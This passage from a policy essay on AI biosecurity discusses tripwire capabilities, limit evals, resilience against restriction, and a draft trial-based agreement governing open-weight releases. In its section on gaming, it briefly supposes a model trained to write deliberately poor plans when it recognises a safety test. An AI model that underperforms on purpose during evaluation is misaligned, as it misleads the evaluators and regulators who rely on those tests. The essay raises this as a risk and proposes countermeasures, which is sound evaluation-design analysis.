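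His main example is a model that can advise an attacker who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give the attacker a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Its developer would then have to reliably stop users from getting such advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the weights.

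An open release would fail both conditions, but Karnofsky does not settle whether such a commitment should cover open models. He thinks some risks might justify tighter security for closed models but not giving up an open model.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) chooses tripwires by looking for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. The damage must remain likely even after people respond to early incidents. Fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first cases.

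Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run within a year or so. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but no practical test would remain to show that. He argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. This is a good answer to a sceptic who always asks for one more study, because both sides would know in advance which study is the last.

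Limit evals are expensive, so developers would start with easier tests and treat a model's failure on them as reassuring. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) similarly proposes watching for abilities that come before the dangerous one.

The main weakness is enforcement. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but there was no established way to check a developer's own decision that a risk was acceptable. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that would release a developer if a rival outside the agreement was close to building a more capable model. Few companies might sign without this clause, but it could let the promise lapse just when competition makes it most useful.

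### Getting the evidence in time

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* introduced the evidence dilemma, warning that if AI abilities leap suddenly, it could be impossible to reduce a risk by the time the evidence for it is strong. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, likewise argues that many risks yet to emerge could do so quickly.

The *International AI Safety Report* mentions two partial remedies. A framework can require protections when new evidence of risk appears, or it can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Companies have sometimes moved towards the stricter approach voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for high-risk models to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, although it lacked what it called "definitive evidence" that they were needed.

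There is little time to gather this evidence, but it may be enough. The 2025 laboratory trial took about eight months from start to publication, while the best open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the gap in biology is similar, the results of a trial that begins when a new closed model appears would be published only after an open model had caught up.

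Most of that delay came after the laboratory work ended. Researchers who pre-register a trial have already decided how to analyse it, so they could give regulators the main result within about a month. Eight weeks of laboratory work and a month of analysis would fit inside the gap if the laboratory, staff and participants were ready when the model came out. Otherwise, the evidence would come too late unless somebody delayed the open release.

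### Resilience instead of restriction

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for relying less on controlling models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to resist harm, keep working while it happens, recover, and adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case, observing that many approaches to AI risk focus on identifying dangerous abilities and controlling access to them.

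In biology, resilience would include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early, tracing contacts, and stockpiling drugs and vaccines. Money for resilience in general is growing. Bengio and colleagues described industry-linked commitments in the tens of millions of dollars in February 2026. By September the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

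Paying for better detection of outbreaks avoids much of the argument about evidence. It would help against natural epidemics too, so nobody has to prove first that chatbots help terrorists. It also works against attacks that use models people have already downloaded.

The weakness of this approach is that some defences take a long time to develop. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to make testing faster, which would help, but an attacker wouldn't have to wait for that reform.

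Suppose an engineered virus has infected 100 people and the number doubles every week. After 100 days it would have infected about 2 million, so even a vaccine developed very quickly would come too late for much of the outbreak. If masks, cleaner indoor air and quarantines slowed the doubling to every two weeks, the figure would be about 14,000. These faster measures would matter most at first, and governments would need to prepare them before the attack.

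There is also little evidence about how well resilience measures work against harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A sceptic who wants demonstrated harm before restricting a model should also want resilience to have some demonstrated benefit before relying on it.

Restriction and resilience can support each other, since delaying a dangerous release gives people time to develop defences that can't be built quickly. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and object mainly when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. That objection would be fair if nobody built defences during the delay.

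### A draft agreement for biology

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for AI developers, includes thresholds for dangerous abilities, an early warning procedure, rules for halting development, and accountability. A government could use a similar structure for an agreement between open-weight developers and advocates of restriction. The numbers in this draft are illustrative.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, government testers remove the model's refusals and ask it for 100 plans for harmless tasks like those in the 2025 laboratory trial. The developer may publish if scientists judge fewer than 80 of the plans workable. The test checks plans because bad plans caused many of the failures in 2025.

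If the model passes, the developer may offer it as a closed model but must withhold its weights for six months. During that time, testers run a pre-registered trial with 360 novices using the model and 360 using only the internet. A trial of that size has a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6 to 12 percent. At the 2025 trial's cost per participant, it would cost about $9 million, while training a frontier model can cost billions.

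A panel judges the trial. Open-weight developers choose two of its members, biosecurity organisations choose two, and the two sides jointly choose three statisticians. The panel approves the tasks and the analysis before the trial starts. Afterwards it decides only whether the testers followed the plan and what the result was.

Both sides agree in advance that a gain of five percentage points is large enough to matter. The hold ends if the whole 95 percent confidence interval is below five points, and a restriction follows if the whole interval is above zero. The table shows three possible results if 22 of the 360 people without the model succeed.

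| Successes with the model | Estimated gain | 95% interval | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 360 | 0.6 points | −3.0 to 4.1 | The developer may publish |
| 33 of 360 | 3.1 points | −0.8 to 6.9 | One repeat trial, with the hold extended by up to six months |
| 45 of 360 | 6.4 points | 2.2 to 10.6 | No publication for a year |

If the combined result is still inconclusive after a repeat trial, the developer may publish. Uncertainty can therefore delay publication for up to a year. Neither side would get the rule it prefers, but advocates of restriction would get a delay before publication, which is irreversible, and developers would know when the delay ends. The 2025 trial was inconclusive under these rules because it couldn't rule out a gain of about seven points.

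The year-long ban ends early if a new trial rules out a five-point gain. It also ends early if the developer produces a version that still fails the early test after testers try to retrain it. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can resist such retraining ten times as well as protections added later, though it may weaken useful abilities. The ban also ends if an equally capable model can already be downloaded from abroad, because restricting this one would then mostly inconvenience honest users.

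Sceptics could reasonably complain that the threshold is too low, because completing the tasks is only part of an attack. If one in five of those who completed them could do the rest, a rise from 6 to 12 percent would raise the overall chance of success from 1.2 to 2.4 percent, far below Karnofsky's example of 10 percent. The draft includes this safety margin on purpose, as the Carnegie Endowment paper recommends, because the next model may be much better and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The margin will also delay some harmless models.

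### How each side could game it

A developer could train a model to write poor plans whenever it recognises the early test. The developer could also publish a model that scores just below the threshold and leave outsiders to improve it. Testers would need to use unfamiliar tasks and fine-tune the model themselves before scoring it.

Developers would also benefit if people in the internet-only group secretly used AI, because this would shrink the measured gain. Supervised computers would make that harder. Running a small, careless trial would not help developers much, because under this draft a wide confidence interval leads to a longer hold. Under a rule that restricts models only after a significant result, a wide interval would have the same effect as finding no harm.

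Advocates could push for tasks where models help a great deal but that hardly matter to an attacker. They could also repeat trials until one triggered a ban. Even if a model gave no help at all, each trial would have about a 2.5 percent chance of triggering a ban, and ten trials would have a 22 percent chance of triggering at least one. Only trials the panel registered in advance should count. Advocates might also press to lower the early test's threshold until every new model faced a six-month hold, so the agreement should fix that threshold for a set period.

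Officials could misuse the agreement too, by failing to fund the trial while the hold stayed in place. The hold should therefore expire if the testers miss their deadline, unless the developer caused the delay by withholding access to the model.
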